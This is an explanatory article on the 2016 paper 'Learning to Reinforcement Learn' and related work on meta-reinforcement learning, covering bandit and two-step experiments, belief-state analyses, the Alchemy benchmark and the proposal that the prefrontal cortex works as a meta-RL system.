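# "Learning to Reinforcement Learn" (2016): agents that learn with frozen weights, and the dispute over whether they are mesa-optimizers

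## How can a network keep learning after its weights are frozen?

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a way to train a neural network so that it keeps learning after training ends. The researchers froze all the network's weights, gave it new choice problems, and found that its choices still improved from one attempt to the next. They concluded that training had produced a second learning algorithm inside the network, separate from the one used to train it. The group later based a theory of the brain's prefrontal cortex on this idea. AI safety researchers later cited the paper when discussing mesa-optimization, the possibility that a trained model itself searches among options according to its own objective.

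### Two places to store what an agent learns

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and acts. It then receives a numerical reward, and the surroundings move to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and an RL algorithm is a method for improving the policy using the record of what happened. In deep RL the policy is a neural network, and training it takes a great deal of experience. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) wrote in *RL²* that the best Atari results of the time required nearly 40 days of non-stop play per game, compared with two hours for a human player. They attributed this to the lack of a good prior, which forces the agent to build its knowledge of the world from scratch each time.

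A neural network has two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the strengths of the connections between its units, and only a training algorithm changes them. The activations are the values the units take at a given moment, and they change with every input. In a plain feedforward network, the activations from one input don't affect how the network processes the next. A recurrent network feeds its activations back to itself, so it can retain information about earlier inputs. Wang and colleagues used a recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), in which cells hold a value in a loop while adjustable gates control what enters and leaves. Such a network can therefore store what it learns slowly in its weights, or from one step to the next in its activations.

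Meta-learning, or learning to learn, exploits the difference. A slow process learns across many related tasks and shapes a fast process that handles each single task. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook. Training it from scratch in every customer's kitchen would be slow and possibly dangerous, so its makers train it in many kitchens beforehand, until it can quickly find the pots and spices in a new one. According to the survey, this advance training needs far more data than ordinary training, and the robot may learn quickly only in kitchens like those it trained in.

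### Fixed-weight learning before 2016

In 1990, 26 years before *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Cotter and Conwell's *Fixed-weight networks can learn* proved that a recurrent network whose weights never change can approximate a learning algorithm that works by changing weights. The theorem covered most of the networks and learning algorithms then in use. The numbers that such an algorithm would store as weights instead become signals circulating in the network's loops, and the fixed weights encode the rule for updating those signals.

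A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't provide a way to find them. In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) found them by gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. They reasoned that any recurrent network with random weights already implements a learning algorithm, though a very inefficient one, and that training the weights improves it.

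Their simplest test used the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND, OR and XOR. The network saw 100 blocks of 256 random examples, and the function changed from block to block. On each step it received the two inputs and the correct answer to the previous step, because it could not otherwise tell which function was in use. After training, an LSTM with six memory cells needed about ten steps to learn each new function. A larger LSTM took about 35 steps to learn a quadratic function drawn from a continuous range. The other recurrent designs they tried did not fully succeed.

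Younger and colleagues also examined the Boolean learner's memory cells and found that each of the sixteen functions had its own binary code across four neurons. The network "learned" a function by recognising which of the sixteen familiar functions was present. This is a modest form of learning, but a very efficient one when no other functions can occur.

Wang and colleagues took their design from a companion paper by the same three researchers, with Hochreiter as lead author. All this earlier work was supervised, so the network was given the right answer after each step. In RL, the agent finds out only what its own action earned, so it must sometimes try an action just to learn what it is worth. A network that does reinforcement learning in its activations must also manage this exploration.

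### The training loop

Wang and colleagues call the method deep meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL). It starts from a distribution D over tasks that differ from one another but share some structure. Training repeats the following loop, and each pass is an episode.

1. Draw a task at random from D and reset the network's activations to their starting values.
2. At each step, feed the network the current observation (if the task has one), its own last action and the reward which that action brought.
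3. Let the network put out a probability for each possible action, draw an action accordingly, and collect the reward.
4. Give the same reward to the training algorithm, which adjusts the weights.
5. When the episode has run its fixed length, return to the first step.

The training algorithm was advantage actor-critic, a standard method. One output of the network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates the reward still to come. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if worse.

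Formally, the action at step t may depend on the whole history of the episode so far,

H_t = {x_0, a_0, r_0, …, x_(t−1), a_(t−1), r_(t−1), x_t},

where x stands for observations, a for actions and r for rewards. Training looks for the weights that maximise the sum of rewards over all steps and all episodes. Nothing in this objective mentions learning. But the network starts each episode without knowing which task it faces, and no fixed habit does well on all of them. Weights that make later actions depend on earlier rewards will collect more, so the training algorithm favours them. The reset matters here too, because it wipes out whatever the activations held about the last task and leaves only what the weights have absorbed about the whole family.

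During training, the network receives reward as an input, and the training algorithm also uses reward to adjust the weights. Once the weights are frozen, the network still receives reward as an input, but reward no longer changes the weights. If the agent still adapts to a new task, the adaptation must be happening in its activations. The following pages call the process that carries out this adaptation the learned procedure.

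In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues list three ingredients: a deep RL algorithm that trains a recurrent network, a training set of interrelated tasks, and network input that includes the last action and the last reward. None of these was unusual in 2016. The researchers note that other groups had already used RL to train recurrent networks on mazes that changed between episodes. They thought the same effect had almost certainly occurred there, although nobody had described it in those terms.

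### A hundred pulls on two arms

The first of the paper's seven experiments used a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise gives 0. For each episode of 100 pulls, the researchers drew two new probabilities, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They trained an LSTM of 48 units for 20,000 episodes, with its last action, the last reward and the number of the current pull as inputs. They then froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and ran 300 new episodes.

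"Learning to Reinforcement Learn" scores the agent by its regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 to the regret, whatever reward that pull happens to give. An agent choosing at random pulls the worse arm about 50 times in 100 and ends with a regret of about 25. An agent that pulls it only eight times before settling on the better arm ends with a regret of 4.

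A sensible agent only needs to keep a running count of each arm's wins and losses. If every payoff probability is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for an arm is (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2), which gives 1/2 for an arm not yet tried. Suppose the agent pulls A, the better arm, and wins, so A's estimate rises to 2/3. It then pulls B and loses, and B's estimate falls to 1/3. The agent should now favor A, but not irrevocably, because two pulls are weak evidence. One time in sixteen, A loses its first pull and B wins. An agent that always follows the higher estimate would then stay with B, giving up an expected 0.5 wins per pull, until B had lost often enough to drop back to A's level (three losses in a row would be enough). An agent that never tried A again could lose far more.

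Wang and colleagues compared the network with three well-known methods of striking that balance.

- Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff probability for each arm at random, in line with the counts so far, and plays the arm with the highest draw. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) sets out the version that starts from a uniform prior. After the win on A and the loss on B above, it would choose A five times in six.
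- UCB (upper confidence bound) adds to each arm's average a bonus that shrinks the more often the arm has had its turn, and plays the arm with the highest total.
- The Gittins index replaces each uncertain arm by an equivalent sure thing, as Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the idea: it is the fixed price per pull at which playing the arm, with the right to stop at any time, would just be worthwhile. The method plays the arm with the highest index.

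The network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher regret than the Gittins method. The paper describes Gittins indices as the Bayesian optimum for this setting, meaning the policy that does best on average over the distribution of tasks. That is slightly too strong. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) points out that the guarantee holds in general only for an endless game with geometrically discounted rewards, and that counter-examples exist for a fixed number of pulls. The Gittins method is therefore very good but may be slightly worse than optimal here.

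Beating the other two is a modest achievement, because the network had trained on exactly this distribution and exactly this length of game. UCB makes no use of how the payoffs are drawn, and Duan and colleagues note that the published bandit algorithms mostly aim at low regret in the long run, which leaves some room to beat them over a short one. The network had also used two million pulls to learn a strategy that a programmer can write in half a dozen lines. The experiment is interesting because nobody programmed that strategy, and the network explores and adjusts with its weights fixed.

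The choice of runs also makes the results look somewhat better. The researchers trained the network under 100 randomly drawn settings of its hyperparameters (here the learning rate and the discount applied to later rewards), but the plotted curves average only the best five. They picked those five using half of the 300 test episodes and plotted the other half, so lucky episodes during selection do not inflate the curves. The curves still show the method under settings that suit it, and a typical run may do considerably worse.

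As a check, the researchers removed the reward input but changed nothing else, so reward was still used to train the weights. Performance dropped to chance, because each arm was equally likely to be the better one and an agent that sees only its own past actions has no evidence about which it is. This confirms that the network adapts within an episode by using the reward it receives as input, not information leaked by some other path.

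### RL², the parallel paper

Duan and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and OpenAI, had the same idea independently and published it in the same month. They called it RL², for using RL to learn an RL algorithm. They too trained a recurrent network on a series of tasks and gave it its past actions and rewards as input. Their network was a GRU, a relative of the LSTM, with 256 units, and they trained it with trust region policy optimization, which limits how far each update may move the policy. The main difference in design is that RL² lets the agent play several rounds on the same task and carries the network's activations over from one round to the next, resetting them only when the task changes. The network also receives a flag that marks the end of each round. Keeping the activations gives the agent a reason to explore in the first round and use what it learns to get more reward in later ones.

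On bandits with independent, uniformly drawn arms, RL² did about as well as the specialised methods in short games and worse in long ones. The figures are total rewards, averaged over 1,000 problems.

| Game | RL² | Gittins | UCB | Thompson sampling | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 83.5 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 76.7 | 49.9 |
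| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 438.9 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 427.2 | 249.6 |

To investigate the gap in the last row, the researchers trained the same network by supervised learning to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it then performed as well as Gittins. So the network could hold a good enough procedure in its activations, but RL had failed to find it.

A second set of tasks added states. Each task had ten states and five actions, with randomly generated rewards and transitions. Over 10 rounds, RL² collected more reward than the best hand-designed algorithm (156.2 against 150.2), but over 100 rounds it collected less (1,913.7 against 1,973.9). Duan and colleagues suggest that 10 rounds are too few to determine the 140 unknown quantities of such a task, so it is better to stop exploring early, and that RL² had learned this in training.

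In the third test, the agent had to find a target in an unknown place in a maze, which it saw in first person. In small mazes it took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first round and 39.1 in the second, so it was evidently using what it had found. But it sometimes lost track of the target and started exploring again. The published maze figures also come from the best run, and results varied greatly with the random starting weights.

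Later tests on harder problems showed limits to the method. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, which shares several authors with the RL² paper, tested it on a grid world whose rules change from task to task. The agent tended to find one goal square and then stop exploring. In mazes, it did better than competing methods that adapt by changing their weights. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, report that RL² is still a baseline for most newer methods, but that on simulated locomotion and robot manipulation it improves a little at first and then hardly at all.

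The effect is now called in-context reinforcement learning, and Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace it to both 2016 papers in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They add that the early agents did well only on tasks similar to those they were trained on. Wang and colleagues at DeepMind had seen this dependence as an advantage. Duan and colleagues mostly drew their bandits and state problems with as little pattern as possible, but the DeepMind group was chiefly interested in families of tasks with a strong common structure, because a learned procedure can exploit that structure and a general-purpose algorithm cannot.

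## What did the network learn, and how does it differ from its training algorithm?

In their other six experiments, Wang and colleagues showed how closely the learned procedure follows the structure of the training tasks. Training took thousands of episodes, but the trained networks adapted to a new task within a few steps, sometimes after only one. Wang and colleagues recorded only the networks' choices in these experiments, and different algorithms can produce the same choices, so later researchers examined the activations.

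### Bandits with a pattern to exploit

In the second experiment, the two arms depended on each other. If one gave a reward with probability p, the other gave one with probability 1 − p. The researchers used an easy version (0.9 and 0.1), a medium one (0.75 and 0.25), a hard one (0.6 and 0.4) and one with p drawn uniformly. They also included the independent arms from the first experiment and tried every combination of training and test versions.

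The dependence makes the problem much simpler. In the medium version, either A is the good arm or B is. A win on A is three times as likely if A is the good one, and so is a loss on B. Together they put the odds at 9 to 1 in favor of A. Both arms also give the same information, so the agent can always play whichever arm is ahead and never has to play the other just to learn about it.

Networks trained on dependent arms did about as well as the Gittins method on dependent tests, and better than networks trained on independent arms. They did worse on independent arms. Both arms may be poor there, so an agent that treats every loss on one as evidence that the other is good will keep switching between them. Networks trained on the easy and medium versions also did well on the hard one, but networks trained only on the hard version did poorly on the others.

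The third experiment required the agent to give up immediate reward to learn which arm gave the most. The agent had eleven arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms, the target, gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.3 meant that arm 3 was the target. On the first pull, the eleventh arm was the worst choice, with an average reward of 0.55, compared with (5 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 1.4 for any of the others.

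Starting with the informative arm is the best choice over the whole episode. An agent that does this and then pulls the target four times collects 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average. Another strategy is to try the first ten arms one after another and stay with the target once it is found. That agent has a one in ten chance of finding the target on each of the five pulls, for totals of 25, 21, 17, 13 or 9, and half the time it never finds the target and collects 5. Its average is 8.5 + 2.5 = 11. The network learned the first strategy. Thompson sampling followed the second, even with the correct prior, and UCB did worse still because it tried every arm once even after finding the target.

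The researchers made the task easier by giving the network the reward in "one-hot" form, with a separate input line for each possible value, so it didn't have to work out an arm's number from a quantity such as 0.3. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues ran nearly the same task without this encoding in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025). Their standard meta-RL network learned to pull the informative arm first, but then did not consistently use the information it gained. The two networks differ in other ways, but the encoding probably mattered a good deal.

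In the fourth experiment the payoff probabilities changed during the episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and the agent had to infer which kind it was in. A standard model of learning, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, keeps an estimate V of what an arm pays and updates it after each reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V).

The learning rate α sets how quickly old rewards lose weight. At α = 0.5, the latest reward makes up half the estimate, which suits an arm whose payoff changes quickly but discards useful information about a stable one.

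The network had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a Rescorla-Wagner learner with the best fixed learning rate (α = 0.5). The Thompson comparison is weak because that baseline assumed a gradual drift at one fixed speed. The researchers then fitted Rescorla-Wagner models to the network's choices. Models whose learning rate could vary between blocks of episodes fitted better, and the fitted rate was higher when payoffs changed quickly. When they applied the same analysis to the fixed-rate learner, they correctly found no such variation. The fitted rate describes the network's behavior and need not correspond to any quantity inside it. The fit improved when the researchers added a term for unexplained choices, which suggests that the network was not running exactly this rule.

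### Did the network plan ahead?

The fifth experiment was a version of the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish model-free from model-based learners. A model-free learner chooses based on stored values of past actions, while a model-based learner uses knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes.

Each round starts in state S1. Action a1 leads to state S2 with probability 0.75 and to S3 with probability 0.25, and action a2 has the reverse odds. These odds never change. In each episode, either S2 or S3 pays a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other pays it with probability 0.1. If S2 is the good state, the first-stage actions are worth

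- a1: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7
- a2: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

(The paper gives 0.9 and 0.1 here, which are the values of the second-stage states.)

Model-free and model-based learners respond differently to a reward that follows a rare transition. Suppose the agent takes a2, reaches S2, which a2 rarely leads to, and is rewarded. A simple model-free learner credits a2 and repeats it. A model-based learner raises its estimate of S2's value and switches to a1, which leads there more often. The paper's text mislabels this example by calling the move from a2 to S3 rare, although it happens three times in four. The rare moves are a1 to S3 and a2 to S2.

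The network's choices showed the model-based pattern, although a model-free algorithm trained it. Citing work by Akam, Costa and Dayan from 2015, Wang and colleagues noted that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the state can produce the same choices. They therefore warned against concluding that the network had learned to plan, and suspected that it worked in this model-free way. Only two tasks were possible, "S2 is good" and "S3 is good", so a network that can tell which is more likely needs just two fixed habits, choosing a1 for the first and a2 for the second, and never has to look ahead.

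### One-trial learning from images

The sixth experiment adapted Harry Harlow's 1949 study of monkeys. Harlow showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and after several trials replaced both with new ones. With enough practice, the monkeys needed only one trial to learn which object in a new pair hid the food. In the network's version, the agent received images of a simulated screen, 84 by 84 pixels in size, and chose between two photographs by turning its view towards one of them. One photograph gave a reward of 1 and the other −1 throughout an episode of up to ten trials, while their left and right positions varied at random. The test photographs came from a set of 1,000 that were not used in training.

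Successful networks guessed on the first trial and chose correctly from the second trial on, even if the first guess had been wrong. The choice rule is trivial (repeat after a win, switch after a loss). The difficult part is applying the rule to an unfamiliar image after seeing it once, and remembering the result through the steps between trials. Training often failed to produce this ability. With the best settings, networks with two stacked LSTMs reached top performance from 43% of random starting points, and networks with a single LSTM did so from 26%.

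Wang and colleagues took the seventh experiment from a paper by Mirowski and colleagues (2016) and reinterpreted it as meta-RL. The agent moved through a maze with a fixed layout, and the goal moved among four alcoves between episodes. A trained agent took about 100 steps to reach the goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits. A feedforward network, which has no memory, showed no such improvement.

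In all six experiments, the weights can absorb whatever stays the same across episodes, which leaves rather little to learn within one.

| Task | Same in every episode | To find out in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent arms | The two probabilities add up to 1 | Which arm is better |
| Eleven arms | The payoffs and the informative arm's code | The target's number |
| Changing payoffs | The two probabilities add up to 1 | Which arm is better now, and how fast this changes |
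| Two-step task | Where the actions lead | Which second-stage state is good |
| Photographs | One image always pays | Which image |
| Maze | The layout | Which alcove |

### Tracking a belief about the task

The right-hand column suggests that the activations might hold a belief state, which is a summary of past observations that contains everything an agent needs to know about which task it faces. In the two-step task, the belief state is a single number, the probability that S2 is the good state. It starts at 0.5, rises to 0.9 after one reward in S2, and reaches about 0.99 after a second. In general, Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each possible task by the probability that the task would have produced the latest outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

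Why should training on reward produce anything like Bayes' rule? Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give an argument that is easiest to follow for prediction. Let θ stand for the task, P(θ) for how often training draws it, and τ for a sequence of observations. Training minimises the average loss over tasks and sequences,

E[loss] = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) · loss(π, τ),

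where π is the network's strategy. The loss depends on the sequence but not directly on the task, so the network is in effect fitting the overall mix of sequences, P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ). With the standard logarithmic loss, the best strategy reproduces that mix exactly. Its prediction for the next observation x_t, given everything before it, is then

π(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_<t) P(x_t | θ, x_<t).

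This is the Bayesian answer: each task's prediction, weighted by the current probability of that task.

If coins have uniformly distributed biases, then among all training sequences that begin heads, tails, heads, the next toss is heads three times in five. A network that learns this frequency gives the same answer as the formula (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2) from the first bandit experiment, without being given Bayes' rule. For agents that act, the same reasoning implies that the policy with the highest average reward over the task distribution is the Bayes-optimal one, which explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. A memory that tracks the belief state is enough to carry out this policy. This reasoning describes the best possible network, which training may not find.

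Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested the idea indirectly. They compared an ordinary meta-RL agent with a second agent whose activations they erased after every round. From the second round on, they told the second agent which task it was in. The two agents learned and behaved alike. In a bandit where one arm always pays and the other never does, both averaged 9.5 rewards in ten pulls, which is half a reward for the first guess and nine for the rest. They also matched in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other. Alver and Precup took this as confirmation that the activations act as a belief state. The result supports this less strongly than they claimed, because with two possible tasks and a single observation that settles which one it is, any successful agent has to carry that fact forward in some form.

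Their account helps explain the two-step task. To update its beliefs correctly, a network must have learned how actions lead to states and rewards, so its choices will look model-based. This fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion. The knowledge can be stored in the weights as a rule for updating the belief, without the network looking ahead when it chooses.

### Comparing the internal states

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) directly compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal solutions. They trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each 20 steps long, for which they could compute the optimal solution. The trained networks' behavior was almost indistinguishable from that solution. Vladimir Mikulik had also co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization.

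The researchers then treated both the trained network and the Bayesian agent as state machines, each with an internal state, a rule for updating it, and a rule for turning it into an output. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation turns every state of the second into a state of the first, and the two machines' updates and outputs still match. For a simple two-armed bandit, the Bayesian agent's state is the count of wins and losses on each arm. The researchers fed both agents the same history and trained a separate small network to translate between their states. They then measured how far the translated states and the resulting outputs were from the real ones.

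Translating the network's states into the Bayesian agent's worked very well, but translating in the other direction sometimes produced noticeably different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the network stores more than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the Bayesian agent ends in the same state after both. The network may end in two different states, and a fixed translation can't map the Bayesian agent's one state to both.

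They point out that even untrained networks did well on the comparison of states in the bandit tasks, which weakens that test. This is probably because a random recurrent network keeps a distinct trace of every history, and a flexible translator can recover the counts from it. The agreement in outputs is therefore the more important evidence. Together with the near-identical behavior, it makes a good case that these networks track something equivalent to a belief state, at least in small problems where training succeeds.

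Kuo and colleagues applied the same method to a wider range of tasks in 2025. Standard meta-RL networks again came close to the optimal reward on most of them, without learning compact belief states. The researchers then trained a second kind of network, whose memory was trained only to predict the next observation and reward. Its states matched the Bayesian ones more closely, and it solved two tasks that the standard network failed, the eleven-armed bandit and the hardest version of a game in which the agent must find treasure behind one of two doors and avoid a tiger. It also adapted better when the task changed. Both kinds of network trained on a version of the tiger game in which listening at the doors gave the right answer 70% of the time. When the researchers raised this to 80%, the predictive network scored −15.9 on average and the standard one −25.6.

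Knowing an agent's belief state does not explain how it chooses actions in a larger problem. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied this in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which looks back over stored records of its past inputs. The transformer learned to find rewards in new grids and branching mazes. Its choices did not depend on the records of places between its position and the goal, as step-by-step planning would require. It also lacked the usable stored values of a model-free learner. On grids, it appeared to work out the direction of the goal and head that way. In the branching mazes, it marked the records on the route to the reward and looked up the mark when it had to choose.

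Fang and Rajan contrast this with the model-based planning they think the 2016 paper suggests. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues themselves doubted that reading and expected learned procedures to fall in a "grey area" between the two categories. Unlike the 2016 networks, the transformer learned from examples of correct actions, using records that another policy had collected, so it never had to explore.

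### Where the learned procedure fails

The dependence on familiar tasks can be severe. Alver and Precup cite a simulated ant robot that had trained only on walking forward and could not adapt to walking backward. Even a perfect Bayesian agent has this problem. If its training never included a bandit with two good arms, it gives that case a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) makes the more general point that such agents act in new situations as if the odds were known, whereas people tend to be wary when the odds are unknown.

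The method can also fail on the tasks it trains on. Wang, King and colleagues built a video game to test this in *Alchemy* (2021). (Jane Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick worked on both this and the 2016 paper.) The player dips stones into potions to raise the stones' value. A hidden "chemistry" determines the potions' effects, and it stays the same for the ten trials of an episode and then changes. There are 167,424 possible chemistries, but they share rules that a player can learn. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects.

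| Player | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| Agent with an LSTM (IMPALA) | 140.2 |
| Agent with a transformer (VMPO) | 156.2 |
| The same, on a version without graphics | 155.4 |
| Random dipping until a stone reaches top value | 145.7 |
| Bayesian player that knows the general rules | 284.4 |

After a billion training episodes on the version without graphics, the agent played little better than random dipping. Its actions revealed enough to identify the chemistry, but it didn't use that information. It used as many potions in the last trial as in the first. When the researchers supplied the correct belief state as an extra input, its score rose sharply, so the agent could act on a belief it was given but had not learned to form one itself. Duan and colleagues had seen a similar gap in their 50-armed bandit.

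The agent did improve when the researchers also trained it to report how many stones and potions of each kind were present. On the version without graphics, its score came close to the Bayesian player's, with no extra information at test time. This agrees with Kuo and colleagues' finding that reward alone can be too weak a signal for learning a good internal summary. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) adds further support by showing that a network trained to predict outcomes in a simplified Alchemy was a workable substitute for exact Bayesian inference.

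Others have made progress on Alchemy with different methods. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports significant improvements from an agent with built-in planning. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (2024, later updated with models from 2025), Sawyer, Ke and colleagues gave a text version to four language models that had no special training for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and, by a smaller margin, o4-mini beat random dipping. Without hints, none of the four improved significantly over an episode, though Gemini already played well in the first trial. When told to summarise their observations after each trial, all but o4-mini improved over the episode. These models are now out of date, and the tests covered only ten episodes per condition.

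## Does the prefrontal cortex learn in the same way?

In 2018 the DeepMind group proposed that the brain learns at two levels, as their networks do. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, by Wang and Kurth-Nelson with Botvinick, Demis Hassabis and four others, suggests that dopamine, a chemical messenger, slowly adjusts the connections of the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, and that activity in this region then carries out a second, faster RL procedure. Later animal experiments support the division into slow and fast learning but raise doubts about the role the theory gives dopamine.

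### Puzzles in the standard theory

Many dopamine neurons fire in a brief burst when a reward is better than expected and fall silent when an expected reward fails to arrive. Most neuroscientists therefore take this brief ("phasic") dopamine to signal the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. In its usual form the error at step t is

δ_t = r_t + γV_(t+1) − V_t,

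where r_t is the reward, V_t and V_(t+1) are the estimates of future reward before and after the step, and γ discounts the future slightly. The training algorithm of the 2016 networks uses a close relative of this quantity. In the standard theory, the error strengthens or weakens connections in the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions, so that animals come to repeat what has paid off.

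Wang and Kurth-Nelson describe two observations that fit this theory badly. First, neurons in the prefrontal cortex also track recent actions and rewards and convert them into values for the available options, so the brain seems to contain two complete RL systems, one that works by changing connections and one that works through activity. Second, dopamine signals reflect knowledge of how a task is built, which a purely model-free system shouldn't have. This counts against some researchers' earlier suggestion that dopamine handles model-free learning and the prefrontal cortex handles model-based learning. In 2018 the group also knew of no direct evidence that a brief dopamine signal can change connections within seconds, as learning from one trial to the next would require.

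Their solution is that one system trains the other.

| In the networks | In the brain, according to the theory |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Prefrontal cortex, with the parts of the striatum and thalamus connected to it |
| Weights | Strengths of the connections in this circuit |
| Error signal of the training algorithm | Phasic dopamine |
| Learned procedure | Activity in the circuit |
| Family of tasks | The related problems an animal meets over time |

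On this account, dopamine acts mainly over long series of tasks, while the learning within each task takes place in prefrontal activity. The circuit also supplies the value estimates V used to compute the prediction error, so whatever it has learned about a task will affect the dopamine signal. This would explain the second observation.

### Six simulations

The researchers tested the idea by training networks on six tasks from published experiments, then freezing the weights and comparing the results with the animal or human data. They looked for qualitative effects and did not tune the networks to fit the data. This removes one easy way of producing agreement, but the evidence is therefore a similarity of patterns, not a measured goodness of fit. The researchers also already knew the experimental findings when they chose which ones to compare.

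The first simulation was based on a task in which monkeys chose between two targets, and each target became more likely to give a reward the longer it went unchosen. In the network's version, a target with a 0.1 probability of reward straight after being chosen reaches 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, after four trials in which it isn't chosen. Choosing the poorer target now and then is therefore worthwhile, and both the monkeys and the network divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards each target had brought. Researchers had found neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex that encoded the last choice, the last reward and the current values, and the network's units encoded the same things. But any successful learner would have to carry this information in some form.

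The second simulation was about learning rates. People learn faster when payoffs are changing than when they are stable, and activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex follows this volatility. The network behaved in the same way, and 37 ± 1% of its units tracked volatility. When the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked it most strongly, the network learned more slowly. The learning rates estimated from its choices were orders of magnitude above the 0.00005 used to train the weights. The size of this gap means little, because the estimated rates describe how much the latest reward counts, while the training rate controls how far a weight moves per update. The network had practised on episodes of varying volatility, and the researchers assume that people bring equivalent experience from everyday life.

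The third simulation addressed how dopamine responses can reflect changes in reward that an animal has inferred but not yet experienced. In the original experiment, a target appeared on the left or the right, and only one side was rewarded at any given time. Suppose the left target brings a reward of 1, the right brings 0, and both are equally likely to appear. Before the target appears, the monkey expects 0.5. Ignoring discounting, a left target then produces an error of +0.5 and a right target −0.5. Now the sides swap, and the monkey discovers this when a left target brings no reward. A learner that only stores past experience would still respond to the next right target with −0.5. The monkeys' dopamine neurons immediately responded to it as better than expected, and so did the network's prediction errors, because the network had learned that exactly one side is rewarded at a time. However,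 the monkeys' dopamine response was weaker for inferred changes than for experienced ones, and the network did not reproduce this difference.

### The two-step task again

The fourth simulation returned to the two-step task, where the 2016 network had made choices that looked model-based, though it was not necessarily planning. This time the researchers compared the network with rats. Akam, Costa and Dayan had described two ways a model-free learner could produce the same pattern. One is to treat the last result as a cue, with a separate habit for each case, such as "after a reward in S2, choose a1". Such a learner uses only the last trial, so the researchers estimated how each of the five preceding trials influenced the current choice, depending on whether its transition was common or rare and whether it brought a reward. In both the rats and the network, older trials still pushed the choice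 in the model-based direction, which rules out the cue strategy.

The network may instead have used belief-guided habits, as the group had suspected in 2016. That strategy fitted its choices about as well as planning did. The prediction errors don't distinguish the two strategies either. The network's errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89), and had no relation to the part of a model-free algorithm's errors that the model-based ones left unexplained (r² = 0.00000058). But the model-based algorithm computed its second-stage errors from a belief state, so a network that tracked the same belief without planning could match them just as well.

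The group therefore built a harder test, in which a network had five moves to collect rewards on a fixed map of 32 states. The layout of the rewards changed in every episode, with over a billion possibilities. The network received the new layout as input and had five steps to process it before its first move. It came close to the best possible score on layouts it had never seen, and beat an agent that took the shortest path to the largest reward. This is better evidence that such a network can plan, although it didn't have to explore to find the rewards.

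In the fifth simulation, 14 of 50 networks reached maximal performance on Harlow's task, and the published learning curves average only those 14. The curves resemble those of Harlow's monkeys, but the monkeys' curves end at problem 312, whereas the networks trained for about 100,000 episodes on each of 32 parallel threads. Part of this difference in training arose because the networks also had to learn to see and to aim their gaze.

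The sixth simulation gave dopamine an additional role. The learned procedure needs information about recent rewards, which could come from the taste of juice or from dopamine itself. The researchers split the network into an actor and a critic and fed the actor the prediction error in place of the reward. They then imitated an experiment in which rats chose between a lever with a small, certain reward and one with a larger, uncertain reward. Blocking dopamine when the risky lever gave a reward had made the rats choose it less, and triggering dopamine when it gave none had made them choose it more. Subtracting from or adding to the network's error input had the same effects, even though the weights were frozen. In the standard theory, the rats' choices changed because dopamine altered the connections in their brains. The simulation shows that dopamine could instead have given false information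 about rewards to a procedure that was already running, but it doesn't show that this happened in the rats.

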